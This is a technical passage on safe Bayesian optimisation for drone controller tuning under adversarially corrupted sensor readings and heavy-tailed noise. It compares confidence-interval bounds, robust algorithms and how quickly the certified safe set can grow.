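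Altered settings threaten safety more directly than altered readings, because the drone can leave the safe set even if every certificate is correct. If the adversary can move a setting by at most $r$ and the safety function has Lipschitz constant $L$, the function's value changes by at most $Lr$. The engineer can treat $Lr$ as an additional bounded error in each reading and require a margin of $Lr$ at each setting. With $L = 0.5$ and $r = 0.05$, the added error and the margin are both 0.025. The rest of this section concerns altered readings.

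### How alterations enter the estimate

The posterior mean is a weighted sum of readings, so the alterations shift it by $\sum_i h_i(x)\,c_i$. The shift is largest when the adversary spends its whole budget on the reading with the largest weight:

$$\Big|\sum_i h_i(x)\,c_i\Big| \le C \max_i |h_i(x)|.$$

After $n$ flights at a single setting with $k(x,x)=1$, every reading has weight $1/(n+\rho^2)$ in the estimate. The adversary can therefore shift the estimate by about $C/n$, whether it alters one reading or all of them.

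Bogunovic and colleagues prove a more general bound of $C\sigma_t(x)/\rho$. At the repeated setting, this bound is about $C/\sqrt n$, which is much larger than the exact effect. For $C = 5$, reaching an accuracy of 0.1 takes 50 readings when calculated from the exact effect and 2,500 when calculated from the general bound.

The factor of $\sqrt n$ disappears in the last step of their proof. They start from the product bound of the first section, with the alterations in place of the noise:

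$$\frac{\sigma_t(x)}{\rho}\sqrt{c^\top K_t(K_t+\rho^2I)^{-1}c}.$$

They then replace the square root by its largest possible value, $C$. At a repeated setting, the square root depends only on the sum of the alterations and is at most $C/\sqrt{n+\rho^2}$, so the expression before this step gives the exact effect. The looser form suits a regret proof because a standard lemma limits the sum of posterior standard deviations over a run. An engineer who wants a certificate can compute the weights from the settings flown and use the tighter limit.

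### Enlarged confidence intervals

GP-UCB does not allow for corruption. In an illustration by Bogunovic and colleagues, an adversary with a small total budget of 3.5 misled it permanently by lowering readings near the best setting by a third of the maximum. GP-UCB stopped sampling that region early and spent the rest of its 50 rounds around a worse peak. An optimizer has no reason to return to a setting that looks too bad, so it doesn't correct the error as it could for a setting that looks too good.

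The remedy is to widen every interval by the most the adversary can do. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the following holds at all settings and in all rounds:

$$|f(x) - \tilde\mu_t(x)| \le \Big(\beta_{t+1} + \frac{C}{\rho}\Big)\,\sigma_t(x).$$

Here $\tilde\mu_t$ is the posterior mean computed from the altered readings, and $\beta_{t+1}$ is a valid multiplier for the noise alone. The noise part still holds because it allows settings to depend on the past in any way, including through altered readings.

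With $\rho = 0.1$, a budget of 5 adds 50 to the multiplier. A larger $\rho$ makes this addition smaller and keeps the estimate from following a single altered reading closely, but it also slows learning. The regret analysis uses $\rho = 1$. Running GP-UCB with the enlarged intervals then gives regret of order

$$C\sqrt{\gamma_T T} + B\sqrt{\gamma_T T} + \gamma_T\sqrt T,$$

ignoring the dependence on $\delta$. The last two terms are the usual regret without corruption.

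No algorithm can avoid a loss proportional to $C$. The proof uses two functions with values between $-1$ and $1$, chosen so that any good setting for one is bad for the other. During the first $C$ rounds, the adversary sets all readings to zero before noise is added, so the learner cannot tell the functions apart and loses on the order of $C$ under at least one of them.

### The fast-slow algorithm

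The enlarged intervals increase regret even when nobody corrupts the readings. To avoid this, Bogunovic and colleagues run two learners with separate data. In each round, the slow learner gets the reading with probability $1/C$, and the fast learner gets it otherwise. The adversary cannot see the draw, so on average the slow learner receives about $1/C$ of the corruption, which totals at most 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it receives at most $3 + B_0\ln(1/\delta)$, where $B_0$ bounds $|f|$ and the size of each alteration. The slow learner's intervals allow for this amount, which does not depend on $C$.

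The fast learner uses ordinary intervals, which are valid only if the readings are uncorrupted. At each setting, it takes the smaller of the two learners' upper ends, then chooses the setting where this value is highest. It therefore never tries a setting that the slow learner has ruled out. If the fast learner's upper end falls below the slow learner's lower end at any setting, the two intervals contradict each other. The algorithm then flags an adversary and switches permanently to the enlarged intervals.

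Without corruption, the regret bound is within a constant factor of the usual one and does not depend on $C$. With corruption, it is about $C$ times the usual bound, up to logarithmic factors, because the fast learner plays about $C$ rounds for each round in which the slow learner can rule something out.

The same idea handles an unknown $C$. The algorithm runs about $\log_2 T$ learners and gives each reading to learner $\ell$ with probability $2^{-\ell}$. Learners with $2^\ell \ge C$ receive little corruption and are reliable. When any learner rules out a setting, all learners with higher probabilities must drop it. The regret has the same form as before, and the algorithm works without identifying the reliable learners.

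### Robust phased elimination

In the 2020 bounds, $C$ multiplies a term that grows at least like $\sqrt T$. The 2022 algorithm separates the two. It works in phases of roughly doubling length, and each phase has three steps:

1. It plans a list of settings by repeatedly picking the one with the largest posterior standard deviation. It updates the standard deviations only when the determinant of $I + K_t/\rho^2$ has grown by a constant factor, so the list contains few distinct settings.
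2. It measures every setting on the list at least a minimum number of times.
3. It drops every setting whose upper end lies below the highest lower end, using intervals from this phase alone.

If a phase has $u$ readings and measures each setting at least $u_{\min}$ times, the corruption adds

$$\frac{C\sqrt u}{u_{\min}\,\rho^2}\,\sigma(x)$$

to the half-width of the interval. For a phase at a single setting with $\rho = 1$, this is about $C/n$, so the bound recovers the exact effect. An error of $C/n$ over the next $2n$ rounds costs $2C$ however long the phases are. This is why the total regret is of order

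$$\sqrt{T\gamma_T} + C\gamma_T^{3/2}$$

up to logarithms, for a finite set of settings. For the squared-exponential kernel with one tuning parameter, $\gamma_T$ grows like $\ln T$. Over a million rounds, and ignoring constants, each unit of budget then adds about 50 to the regret, compared with about 3,700 under the 2020 bound.

The improvement that Bogunovic and colleagues report comes from repeating settings and from a better bound on the result. They attribute part of it to a new estimator, which replaces each reading with the average of all readings at the same setting. This averaging does not change the estimate, because readings at the same setting have equal weights and their weighted sum stays the same. The paper's own proof shows this for the noise.

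The experiments covered a synthetic function and a simulated robot that pushes an object, each with 100 settings, 50,000 rounds and budgets of 50 and 100. The regret of ordinary GP-UCB grew linearly under four of five attacks on the synthetic function and two of five on the robot. Both robust algorithms withstood all the attacks, and the 2020 algorithm usually had lower regret than the new one despite its weaker guarantee. Both ran with the corruption term in the multiplier reduced to a tenth of its theoretical value or less, because that value was too conservative. This reduction is acceptable for optimization, but it invalidates a safety certificate.

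### Certificates with a known budget

If the engineer knows $C$, SafeOpt can use the enlarged intervals without a new proof, because they hold simultaneously at all settings and in all rounds. SafeOpt can intersect them across rounds, and the engineer can replace $C\sigma_t(x)/\rho$ with the tighter term $C\max_i|h_i(x)|$.

The interval at every setting must allow for the adversary's whole budget, since the adversary may have used all of it there. If a drone's true safety value at a setting is 0.05 and the budget is 5, the drone needs more than 100 flights at that setting before the lower end of the interval rises above zero, even without noise. Large discrepancies between readings can reveal part of what the adversary has used. If the sensor is otherwise exact and two readings at the same setting differ by 3, the adversary has used at least 3 of its 5 units. The optimisation problem of Scharnhorst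 and colleagues could use this information if it constrained the sum of the absolute errors instead of each error separately.

The fast-slow algorithm does not reduce this penalty. Its slow learner receives about $1/C$ of the corruption but also only $1/C$ of the readings, so the ratio of corruption to readings stays the same. If $|f|$ and every alteration are at most 0.5, the allowance at a failure probability of 1% is also 5.3, more than the full budget in the drone example.

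### Forging a certificate

If the engineer does not allow for corruption, an adversary can make SafeOpt certify an unsafe setting cheaply. Suppose the drone's true safety value is 0.05 at a time constant of 0.9 seconds and falls at the rate $L = 0.5$ for smaller ones, so that it is $-0.1$ at 0.6 seconds. SafeOpt certifies 0.6 when the lower end at 0.9 reaches 0.15. With $\rho = 0.1$, a multiplier of 2, $n$ flights at 0.9 and no other errors, the adversary must raise the readings by a total of about

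$$0.1\,n + 0.2\sqrt n.$$

| Flights at 0.9 seconds | Total alteration needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 1.6 |
| 30 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 12 |

The adversary needs the least corruption on the first flight, where changing a reading from 0.05 to 0.35 is enough. SafeOpt never removes a setting from the safe set, so the attack has to succeed only once.

Waiting for more readings raises the cost of the forgery. If $C$ is unknown, no waiting time is long enough, and this holds for every algorithm. Take any function $f$ with $f(x) = -0.1$ at some setting $x$ outside the starting set, let $k(x,x) = 1$, and define

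$$f' = f + 0.2\,k(\cdot,x).$$

The setting is safe under $f'$, with a value of 0.1. The calculation used for the accuracy floor shows that $f$ and $f'$ have the same norm, so a norm bound cannot rule out one without the other. If the true function is $f$, the adversary adds $0.2\,k(x_i,x)$ to the reading at each $x_i$, which makes the readings look exactly like uncorrupted readings of $f'$. This changes the readings by at most 0.2 per flight, or 6 in total over 30 flights.

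If an algorithm certifies $x$ with probability $q$ under $f'$ when nobody interferes, it therefore also certifies $x$ with probability $q$ under $f$. To be safe for every possible $C$, it must keep $q$ at or below $\delta$, however many readings it takes. As with the theorem of Bahadur and Savage, a method that is valid in all cases can almost never certify anything new.

A variation of the construction shows that the $C/n$ rate for a known budget is the best possible. For a setting with a true value of 0.1, the adversary only has to hide a shift of slightly more than 0.1 per reading. With $C = 5$ it can do this for almost 50 readings, so no valid method can certify the setting with appreciably fewer. The argument requires the starting set to be safe under both functions.

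### Recovery after unsafe trials

The algorithms for unknown $C$ do not contradict this result, because they guarantee only that the regret grows slowly. They may act on false confidence intervals until later readings correct the mistake, and by then a drone may already have crashed.

The design allows for such mistakes. With $T = 1{,}000$ and $C = 20$, the learners with $2^\ell < 20$ choose about 94% of the trials, and their intervals may all be wrong. When $C$ is known to be 20 or zero, the fast learner chooses 95% of the trials. Over 30 flights there is a 21% chance that the slow learner is never used, in which case there is no check on the fast learner.

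Assuming that corruption cannot depend on the chosen setting also helps with optimisation but does not ensure safety. Bogunovic and colleagues describe a 2021 method by Kirschner and Krause that, under this assumption, reaches nearly the usual regret by comparing settings with each other, even if every round is corrupted. But a safety certificate needs the actual value of $f$, not just which setting is better. If the adversary adds 0.2 to every reading, the ranking stays the same, but unsafe settings can look safe.

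### A limit on the number of altered readings

A budget $C$ describes occasional sensor failures poorly, because one very large outlier can exceed any budget. *Robust Bayesian Optimisation with Unbounded Corruptions* (Ezzerg, Bogunovic and Knoblauch, 2025) instead limits the number of altered readings to $T_c$ and lets each alteration be arbitrarily large. Its estimate gives full weight to readings within a fixed distance of zero and progressively less to readings beyond it. The distance is a bound on $|f|$ plus a bound on the noise, so unaltered readings almost always keep full weight.

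Regret provably grows more slowly than the number of rounds $T$ as long as the number of alterations $T_c$ grows no faster than about $T^{1/4}$, which is 10 alterations in 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants. Without alterations, the regret bound matches that of GP-UCB. The theorem requires the algorithm to be given $T_c$ as an input.

Their confidence interval is valid for all settings, but it is too wide to certify a drone's settings. It contains the factor

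$$\sqrt{1 + r(1+r)}, \qquad r = \frac{T_c}{\rho^2}$$

for a kernel with $k(x,x) \le 1$. With $\rho = 0.1$ and a single altered reading, the factor is about 100. After 30 flights at one setting, the half-width would be at least 3.7 with a noise multiplier of 2. The reduced weights are no help against the forgery above either, because a reading of 0.35 is plausible and keeps its full weight.

The batch rule based on the median of means adapts more easily. An adversary that alters $T_c$ flights in a batch can spoil at most $T_c$ groups, whatever the size of the alterations. The median then fails only if chance spoils at least $G/2 - T_c$ of the $G$ groups. By Hoeffding's inequality, this has a probability of at most

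$$\exp\!\Big(-2G\Big(\frac14 - \frac{T_c}{G}\Big)^2\Big).$$

In the earlier example with 30 rounds, the rule needed 52 groups of 16 flights per round, or 832 flights. Allowing for five altered flights per round raises this to 87 groups, or 1,392 flights. The increase is moderate, but 832 flights per round was already more than a drone could make.

### Corruption and heavy tails together

*Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption and Heavy-Tailed Noise* (Tani and Futami, 2026) studies linear functions with both a corruption budget and noise that has only a finite moment of order $1+a$. In each round the learner chooses from a new list of options, each with $d$ features. The adversary may alter the reward after seeing both the choice and the uncorrupted reward.

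Their algorithm limits the influence of each reading in two ways. It uses the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, so an extreme reading pulls on the estimate with only limited force. It also divides each error by a scale that rises with $C$ and with the uncertainty about the chosen option. An altered reading would do the most damage where the algorithm knows little, and there it gets less weight. If the moment bound is the same in every round, regret grows like

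$$d\,T^{\frac{1}{1+a}} + d\,T^{\frac{1-a}{2(1+a)}}\max(1,C)$$

up to logarithms. With finite variance ($a=1$) this is $d\sqrt T + dC$. With $a = 0.5$, each unit of corruption costs $T^{1/6}$ times as much, a factor of about 4.6 over 10,000 rounds.

According to the abstract, the algorithm needs no prior knowledge of the moment bound or the total corruption. But the corollaries for when these are unknown still require upper limits on both, and the regret depends on the assumed limit on corruption instead of the true $C$. An overestimate only worsens performance if the goal is a regret guarantee, but a safety guarantee needs some such limit, by the argument about forged certificates.

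In simulations with $d = 10$, 5,000 rounds and corruption budgets of 0 and 100, the algorithm matched an earlier method under Student-t noise and ran several orders of magnitude faster. Under Pareto noise with infinite variance, only the earlier method's regret grew almost linearly. As described, the Pareto noise has a mean of 3 and the test uses the moment bound of the uncentred distribution, so the test seems to violate the zero-mean noise assumption.

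The confidence region behind the theorem holds in all rounds at once and allows choices that depend on past readings. In principle, it could certify linear safety constraints under heavy tails and corruption, but its constants are too large for this in practice. For the Student-t simulation with 95% confidence, the formula gives a multiplier of about 28,000. Even if all 5,000 readings were of the same option, the interval for its value would extend more than 1,800 to either side, although the value lies between $-1$ and 1.

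### Published work on safety under corruption

No published SafeOpt-type algorithm appears to include a corruption budget. *Safety by Design* covers settings its abstract calls adversarial, but the adversary in those settings chooses the circumstances in which the learner must act and does not alter the readings.

The closest work is *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* (2024), which studies a learner that moves through a sequence of states and must keep its average costs below given limits. When $C$ is known, its algorithm widens the confidence intervals for rewards and costs to account for $C$, as Bogunovic and colleagues do. But it uses the wider intervals optimistically, permitting any behaviour that might satisfy the limits. The total violation, without credit for rounds that stay below the limits, therefore grows like $\sqrt T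 + C$, which is about 150 before constants when $T = 10{,}000$ and $C = 50$. A safe explorer would have to use the same intervals pessimistically, permitting only behaviour that satisfies the limits throughout the interval, and would need a starting behaviour known to be safe.

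## How much does each kind of noise slow the growth of the safe set?

The noise assumption determines the width of the confidence intervals, which limits how far a safe explorer can move. If the lower end of the interval at a setting $x$ is $l$, SafeOpt certifies every setting within $l/L$ of $x$, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant. When the estimate is exact and the interval has half-width $w$, the lower end is $f(x)-w$ and the step has length $(f(x)-w)/L$. If $w$ exceeds $f(x)$, no step is possible from $x$.

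### A chain of expansions

Suppose the drone's safety value is 0.2 at a time constant of 0.9 seconds and falls linearly to zero at 0.1 seconds, a slope of 0.25. The engineer knows only that the slope is at most $L = 0.5$. The drone flies at the smallest certified time constant until the half-width there shrinks to $w$, then moves to the new edge of the safe set. The table shows the edge after each step.

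| Step | Edge with $w = 0.02$ | Edge with $w = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Limit | 0.18 | 0.50 |

Each step covers half the remaining distance to the limit, because the true slope is half of $L$. The chain stops at the limit, where the safety value equals $w$. With $w = 0.2$, the chain never leaves 0.9 seconds. These figures assume exact estimates. If the estimate is as low as the interval allows, the lower end of the interval is $f(x)-2w$ and the chain stops where the safety value is $2w$.

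Narrower intervals allow longer steps but require more readings. Suppose the half-width falls as $n^{-p}$ with the number $n$ of readings at a setting, and the safety value stays at $f$ over a long stretch. Reaching a half-width of $w$ at each step then takes a number of readings proportional to $w^{-1/p}$, and the step moves the edge of the safe set by $(f-w)/L$. The total number of readings is smallest at $w = f/(1+p)$, which is two thirds of $f$ for $p = 1/2$ and four fifths for $p = 1/4$. When the intervals shrink slowly, many short steps therefore take fewer readings in total than a few long ones.

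With this choice of $w$, the total number of readings is proportional to $f^{-(1+1/p)}$. Halving the safety margin multiplies the number of readings needed for the same stretch by 8 for $p=1/2$ and by 32 for $p=1/4$.

### Readings needed to halve the width

After $n$ readings at one setting, the posterior standard deviation is about $\rho/\sqrt n$. The noise part of the half-width is this standard deviation times the part of the confidence multiplier that accounts for noise. For sub-Gaussian noise, that part of the multiplier grows only logarithmically, so if we ignore logarithms, the width falls as $1/\sqrt n$ and halving it takes four times as many readings.

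For heavy-tailed noise, Chowdhury and Gopalan proved an interval that shrinks more slowly. It requires a known bound $v$ on the moment of order $1+a$ of the readings. Their algorithm TGP-UCB is the variant of GP-UCB that sets large readings to zero. Its threshold in round $t$ is

$$b_t = v^{\frac{1}{1+a}}\, t^{\frac{1}{2(1+a)}}.$$

The remaining readings are bounded, so the argument for sub-Gaussian noise applies to them with $2b_t$ in place of $R$. But truncation also shifts the mean of a reading by up to $v/b_t^a$, and the threshold has to rise so that this bias fades. The multiplier is

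$$B + \frac{3}{\rho}\, b_t \sqrt{\ln\det(I + K_t/\rho^2) + 2\ln(1/\delta)}.$$

If the drone has made all its flights at one setting, $t = n$ and the noise part of the width falls as $n^{-a/(2(1+a))}$. For finite variance ($a=1$) this is $n^{-1/4}$, so halving the noise part takes 16 times as many readings. For $a=0.5$ it is $n^{-1/6}$, so halving it takes 64 times as many.

Their other algorithm, ATA-GP-UCB, approximates the kernel with a finite number of features, such as sine and cosine waves, and computes a weighted sum of the readings for each direction in feature space. It truncates each product of weight and reading instead of the reading itself. When many readings contribute to a sum, their weights are small, so a lower threshold is enough. The multiplier then grows only as $t^{(1-a)/(2(1+a))}$, which is constant for $a=1$. Halving the width takes 4 times as many readings for $a=1$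 and 8 times for $a=0.5$, the same as for the median of means.

A safe explorer cannot yet rely on this faster rate. The proof assumes that each error has mean zero given all settings up to round $t$, including those chosen after the error occurred. This holds only if the settings are fixed in advance, and neither SafeOpt nor ATA-GP-UCB does that. With sine and cosine features, the interval also includes an approximation error that the theorem gives only up to an unspecified constant, but certifying that a setting is safe requires a numerical value. The TGP-UCB proof avoids both problems because it uses the product bound. SafeOpt could use the TGP-UCB interval without a new safety proof.

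The table compares these rates with those for other kinds of noise. All the rates are for a drone that has made every flight at one setting, and they leave out logarithms.

| What the engineer must know | Interval | Noise part after $n$ readings | Readings to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Gaussian parameter $R$ | Product bound | $R/\sqrt n$ | 4 times |
| Standard deviation at most $s$, independent repeats | Median of means | $s/\sqrt n$ | 4 times |
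| Moment of order $1+a$ of the readings | TGP-UCB | $n^{-a/(2(1+a))}$ | 16 times ($a=1$), 64 times ($a=0.5$) |
| The same, with settings fixed in advance | ATA-GP-UCB | $n^{-a/(1+a)}$ | 4 times ($a=1$), 8 times ($a=0.5$) |
| Noise level $R(x)$ at each setting | Weighted regression | $R(x)/\sqrt n$ | 4 times |
| Corruption budget $C$ | Enlarged interval with exact weights | $C/n$, plus ordinary noise | 2 times for the corruption term |
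| A limit $m$ on every error | Worst-case interval | $m$ | Impossible in general |
| A simulator of the noise | Interval of Tokmak and colleagues | Typical simulated bound | Impossible |

If errors are bounded by $m$ but otherwise unrestricted, the safe set stops expanding early, however long the drone flies. With $m = 0.1$, the edge in the example stops at 0.50 seconds. If the sensor also reads 0.1 too low throughout, the lower bound at 0.9 seconds is zero and the safe set never expands.

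Corruption increases the number of readings needed at every step, because the interval at each new edge of the safe set must allow for the whole corruption budget $C$. With $C = 5$ and a half-width of 0.05, each step takes 100 readings even without noise, unless readings from earlier steps also narrow the interval through the kernel.

When the noise level varies, some steps need many more readings than others. To reach a half-width of half the safety value, the drone needs a number of readings proportional to $(R(x)/f(x))^2$. Suppose the noise level is 0.1 at 0.9 seconds, where the safety value is 0.2, and 0.4 at 0.5 seconds, where the safety value is 0.1. The drone then needs 64 times as many readings at 0.5 seconds as at 0.9 seconds. If noise rises towards the edge of the safe region, the last few steps can take most of the flights.

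### Constants and the length of the run

The constants in these bounds, which the rates leave out, determine whether the drone can take a first step. Suppose its errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the engineer wants a half-width of 0.1 at one setting, with $\rho = 0.1$ and a failure probability of 5%. If the errors are sub-Gaussian with $R=0.1$, the product bound needs 14 flights. The batch rule based on the median of means needs 208 flights per round over 30 rounds, and TGP-UCB needs more than 40 million flights.

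Much of this difference comes from the moment bound in TGP-UCB, which covers the readings and not just the errors. With safety values of up to 0.5, the second moment of the readings can reach 0.26, compared with 0.01 for the errors alone. The width falls only as $n^{-1/4}$, so a constant five times as large requires 625 times as many readings for the same width.

The TGP-UCB multiplier also grows with the total number of rounds, and not with the number of readings at the current setting. While the drone flies elsewhere, a newly computed interval at an old setting gets wider. SafeOpt can keep the old interval, but it starts each new step with a larger multiplier than the last. Inserting the TGP-UCB multiplier into the condition of Berkenkamp and colleagues on the number of rounds $t^*$, with accuracy $\epsilon$ and $N$ reachable grid points, and ignoring logarithms and the information capacity,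 gives

$$t^* \propto \left(\frac{N}{\epsilon^2}\right)^{\frac{1+a}{a}}.$$

For sub-Gaussian noise the exponent is 1, so doubling the number of grid points in the reachable region about doubles the number of rounds needed. With TGP-UCB, the same doubling takes four times as many rounds for $a = 1$ and eight times as many for $a = 0.5$.

An engineer could avoid this growth by starting a new batch of readings at each step and dividing the failure probability among the steps. The multiplier then depends only on the current batch, but the estimate can no longer use readings from earlier settings.

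### The lower bound on regret

Chowdhury and Gopalan also proved a limit that no algorithm can beat. For the squared-exponential kernel, $d$ tuning parameters between 0 and 1, and any algorithm, there are a function with norm at most $B$ and a distribution of readings with a moment of at most $v$ for which the expected regret over $T$ rounds is at least of order

$$v^{\frac{1}{1+a}}\, \Big(\ln\big(v^{-\frac1a} B^{\frac{1+a}{a}}\, T\big)\Big)^{\frac{da}{1+a}}\, T^{\frac{1}{1+a}}.$$

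Apart from the logarithm, this grows as $\sqrt T$ for finite variance, the same as for sub-Gaussian noise, and as $T^{2/3}$ for $a=0.5$.

The construction makes the best setting hard to find by making its nonzero readings rare and large. It uses $M$ possible functions, each close to zero except for one bump of height $\Delta$, which is in a different position for each function. At a setting $x$, a reading is nonzero with probability $|f(x)|\,(\Delta/v)^{1/a}$, and a nonzero reading has absolute value $(v/\Delta)^{1/a}$ and the same sign as $f(x)$. The mean is then $f(x)$, and the moment of order $1+a$ is at most $v$. With $v = 1$ and $\Delta = 0.1$, the top of the bump gives a reading of 10 on average once in 100 readings for $a = 1$, and a reading of 100 once in 1,000 for $a = 0.5$.

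Until the first payoff, a learner sees only zeros and has no clue where the bump is. If it divides $T$ rounds among the $M$ positions, it takes about $T/M$ readings at each. The height $\Delta$ can be chosen so that this many readings at the right position produce about one payoff on average, which means

$$\frac{T}{M}\cdot\frac{\Delta^{(1+a)/a}}{v^{1/a}} \approx 1.$$

The learner then often fails to find the bump and loses about $\Delta$ per round, or $T\Delta \approx v^{1/(1+a)} M^{a/(1+a)}\, T^{1/(1+a)}$ in total. For the squared-exponential kernel, narrow bumps need a large norm, so the number of possible positions $M$ grows only logarithmically in $B/\Delta$. The Matérn kernel has higher exponents because it allows more positions.

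The lower bound also applies to safe explorers, since every setting could be in the starting set. Under heavy tails with $a < 1$, a safe explorer therefore cannot guarantee finding the best setting as quickly as under sub-Gaussian noise. But the bound does not show how many readings it takes to certify a setting as safe, because the rare payoffs in its construction are gains, and missing a gain never makes a trial unsafe.

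If the rare payoffs are negative instead of positive, they set a minimum number of readings for certifying a setting as safe. Suppose every reading at a setting is exactly 0.05, and the engineer knows only that the errors average to zero and have a standard deviation of at most 0.1. These readings could also come from an unsafe setting where one reading in five is slightly below $-0.2$ and the rest are 0.05, which puts the safety value just below zero. That setting would produce 13 readings of 0.05 in a row with probability 5.5%, so the engineer needs at least 14 to keep the risk of certifying an unsafe setting within 5%.

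If every reading is 0.025, the rare reading can be as unlikely as one in 17, and the engineer needs 50 readings. As the margin shrinks further, each halving quadruples the number of readings needed, or multiplies it by eight if the noise has finite moments only up to order 1.5.

The median of means achieves these rates, so no valid method can improve on its exponent. The worse exponent of TGP-UCB comes from the method rather than from heavy tails.

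### A control problem with chi-squared noise

Teutsch and colleagues compared several intervals on a simulated control problem. The state $x$ of the system changes in each time step to

$$0.5x + u - 1 + f(x), \qquad f(x) = e^{-x^2}\sin(10x),$$

where $u$ is the control, with $|u| \le 2.05$. The controller knows everything except $f$. It has to keep the next state at or above $0.05x$, and among the controls that achieve this it chooses the one that minimises the sum of the squared next state and the squared control. It estimates $f$ from noisy readings and allows for the lower end of the confidence interval, with a failure probability of 0.1%. The success rate is the share of 1,000 test states between $-2$ and $2$ at which some permitted control is certifiably safe.

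The noise was chi-squared, meaning each error is the square of a normal variable, shifted and scaled. Its standard deviation was 0.014, while $f$ reaches about 0.98. Chi-squared noise is sub-exponential but not sub-Gaussian. Large errors are always positive, so they make $f$ look larger than it is, which is dangerous here.

After 1,000 readings, the sub-exponential interval, which Teutsch and colleagues derived for noise with exponential tails, made 71.6% of the test states solvable. Their variance-only interval, which applies Chebyshev's inequality to the weighted sum of errors, and the TGP-UCB interval never made any solvable. A refined truncation interval, which Teutsch and colleagues derived by bounding the weighted sum of errors directly, made some states solvable at first but none after 50 readings.

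They also measured the size of the uncertainty region, which is the integral of the half-width over all states. For the variance-only and TGP-UCB intervals, the region grew as data accumulated. The variance-only region was smaller than the TGP-UCB region when there were few readings, but it grew faster. The refined truncation region levelled off and stayed smaller than both. The sub-exponential region was less than a tenth the size of the refined truncation region and less than a hundredth the size of the TGP-UCB region.

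A calculation for a single state shows why the differences are so large. The table gives the noise part of the half-width if all readings come from that state, with the experiment's parameters, 100 grid points and $\rho = 0.1$. It omits the correction between grid points.

| Readings | Sub-exponential | Refined truncation | TGP-UCB | Variance only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.38 | 15 | 15 | 26 |
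| 100 | 0.13 | 9.5 | 9.2 | 81 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 256 |

A safe control exists at state $x$ if the interval's half-width there is at most $1.05 + 0.45x$ plus the estimate of $f(x)$. If the estimate is exact, this limit ranges from almost zero near $x=-0.16$ to about 2.1 near $x = 0.16$. Only the sub-exponential interval ever becomes narrow enough.

The variance-only interval gets wider with more data because it gives round $t$ a share of the failure probability that falls as $1/t^2$. Under Chebyshev's inequality, this multiplies the width by a factor proportional to $t$, which outweighs the $1/\sqrt n$ from averaging. Fixing the number of rounds $T$ in advance stops the growth, but the width after the last round is the same for every $T$.

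The truncation intervals are wide because their threshold depends on the size of $f$. The experiment used a moment bound based on $|f| < 2$, and the threshold rose from 2 to 11 over the run. No reading came near the threshold, so truncation removed nothing, but the intervals still allowed for errors as large as the threshold.

### What the success rates measure

The experiment assumed a norm bound of $B = 1$, which implies $|f| \le 1$. Even without data, this guarantees a safe control at every state above about $-0.11$, or 53% of the test states. The 1,000 readings therefore raised the sub-exponential success rate from about 53% to 71.6%.

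This also suggests why refined truncation did best at the start. Its noise part is near zero far from all readings, so the easy states there remain solvable. But each reading adds more uncertainty nearby than it removes. Fifty readings spread evenly over the range are 0.08 apart, about the kernel's length scale, so no state is far from a reading. The TGP-UCB interval fails from the first reading because its multiplier applies everywhere, including where there are no data.

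The assumed norm bound is too small for the function as described. $f$ is about 0.98 at $x = 0.16$ and $-0.98$ at $x = -0.16$, and the kernel value between these states is practically zero, so the squared norm must be at least 1.9. The norm itself is about 2.4. With $B = 2.4$, no test state would be solvable before the first reading. All the intervals used the same $B$, so their ranking is probably unaffected, but the larger $B$ would lower the success rates, especially with few readings.

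Teutsch and colleagues ran the same control problem with sub-Gaussian noise. Abbasi-Yadkori's interval, which the product bound uses, gave the fewest solved states, and Teutsch's interval gave the most once there were many readings. A 2021 interval by Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe led by less than 1.1% early on, then fell behind because it contains a factor that grows as $\sqrt t$. At a single state this factor cancels the benefit of averaging, so the noise part of the interval stays near $R$. How fast an interval shrinks therefore depends on the proof as well as the noise.

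The chi-squared experiment is of limited use for safe exploration because the sub-exponential interval applies only to measurements planned beforehand. Its small width is not evidence that an interval for adaptively chosen flights would be as narrow. The TGP-UCB interval allows adaptive choices, which accounts for some of its width.

The success rate also does not measure the growth of a safe set, because the test states cover the whole range and the experiment allows measurements at states that earlier readings have not certified. An explorer's readings all lie inside its safe set, but it needs narrow intervals just outside, where most of the width comes from the lack of nearby readings. With a length scale of 0.07, a reading gives the controller almost no information about a state 0.2 away.

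The comparison also favours the sub-exponential interval because it assumes exponential tails, which chi-squared noise has. If the errors followed a Student-t distribution, as for sensor B, that interval would no longer be valid. The only valid intervals left in the experiment would be the three that could not solve a single state after 1,000 readings.
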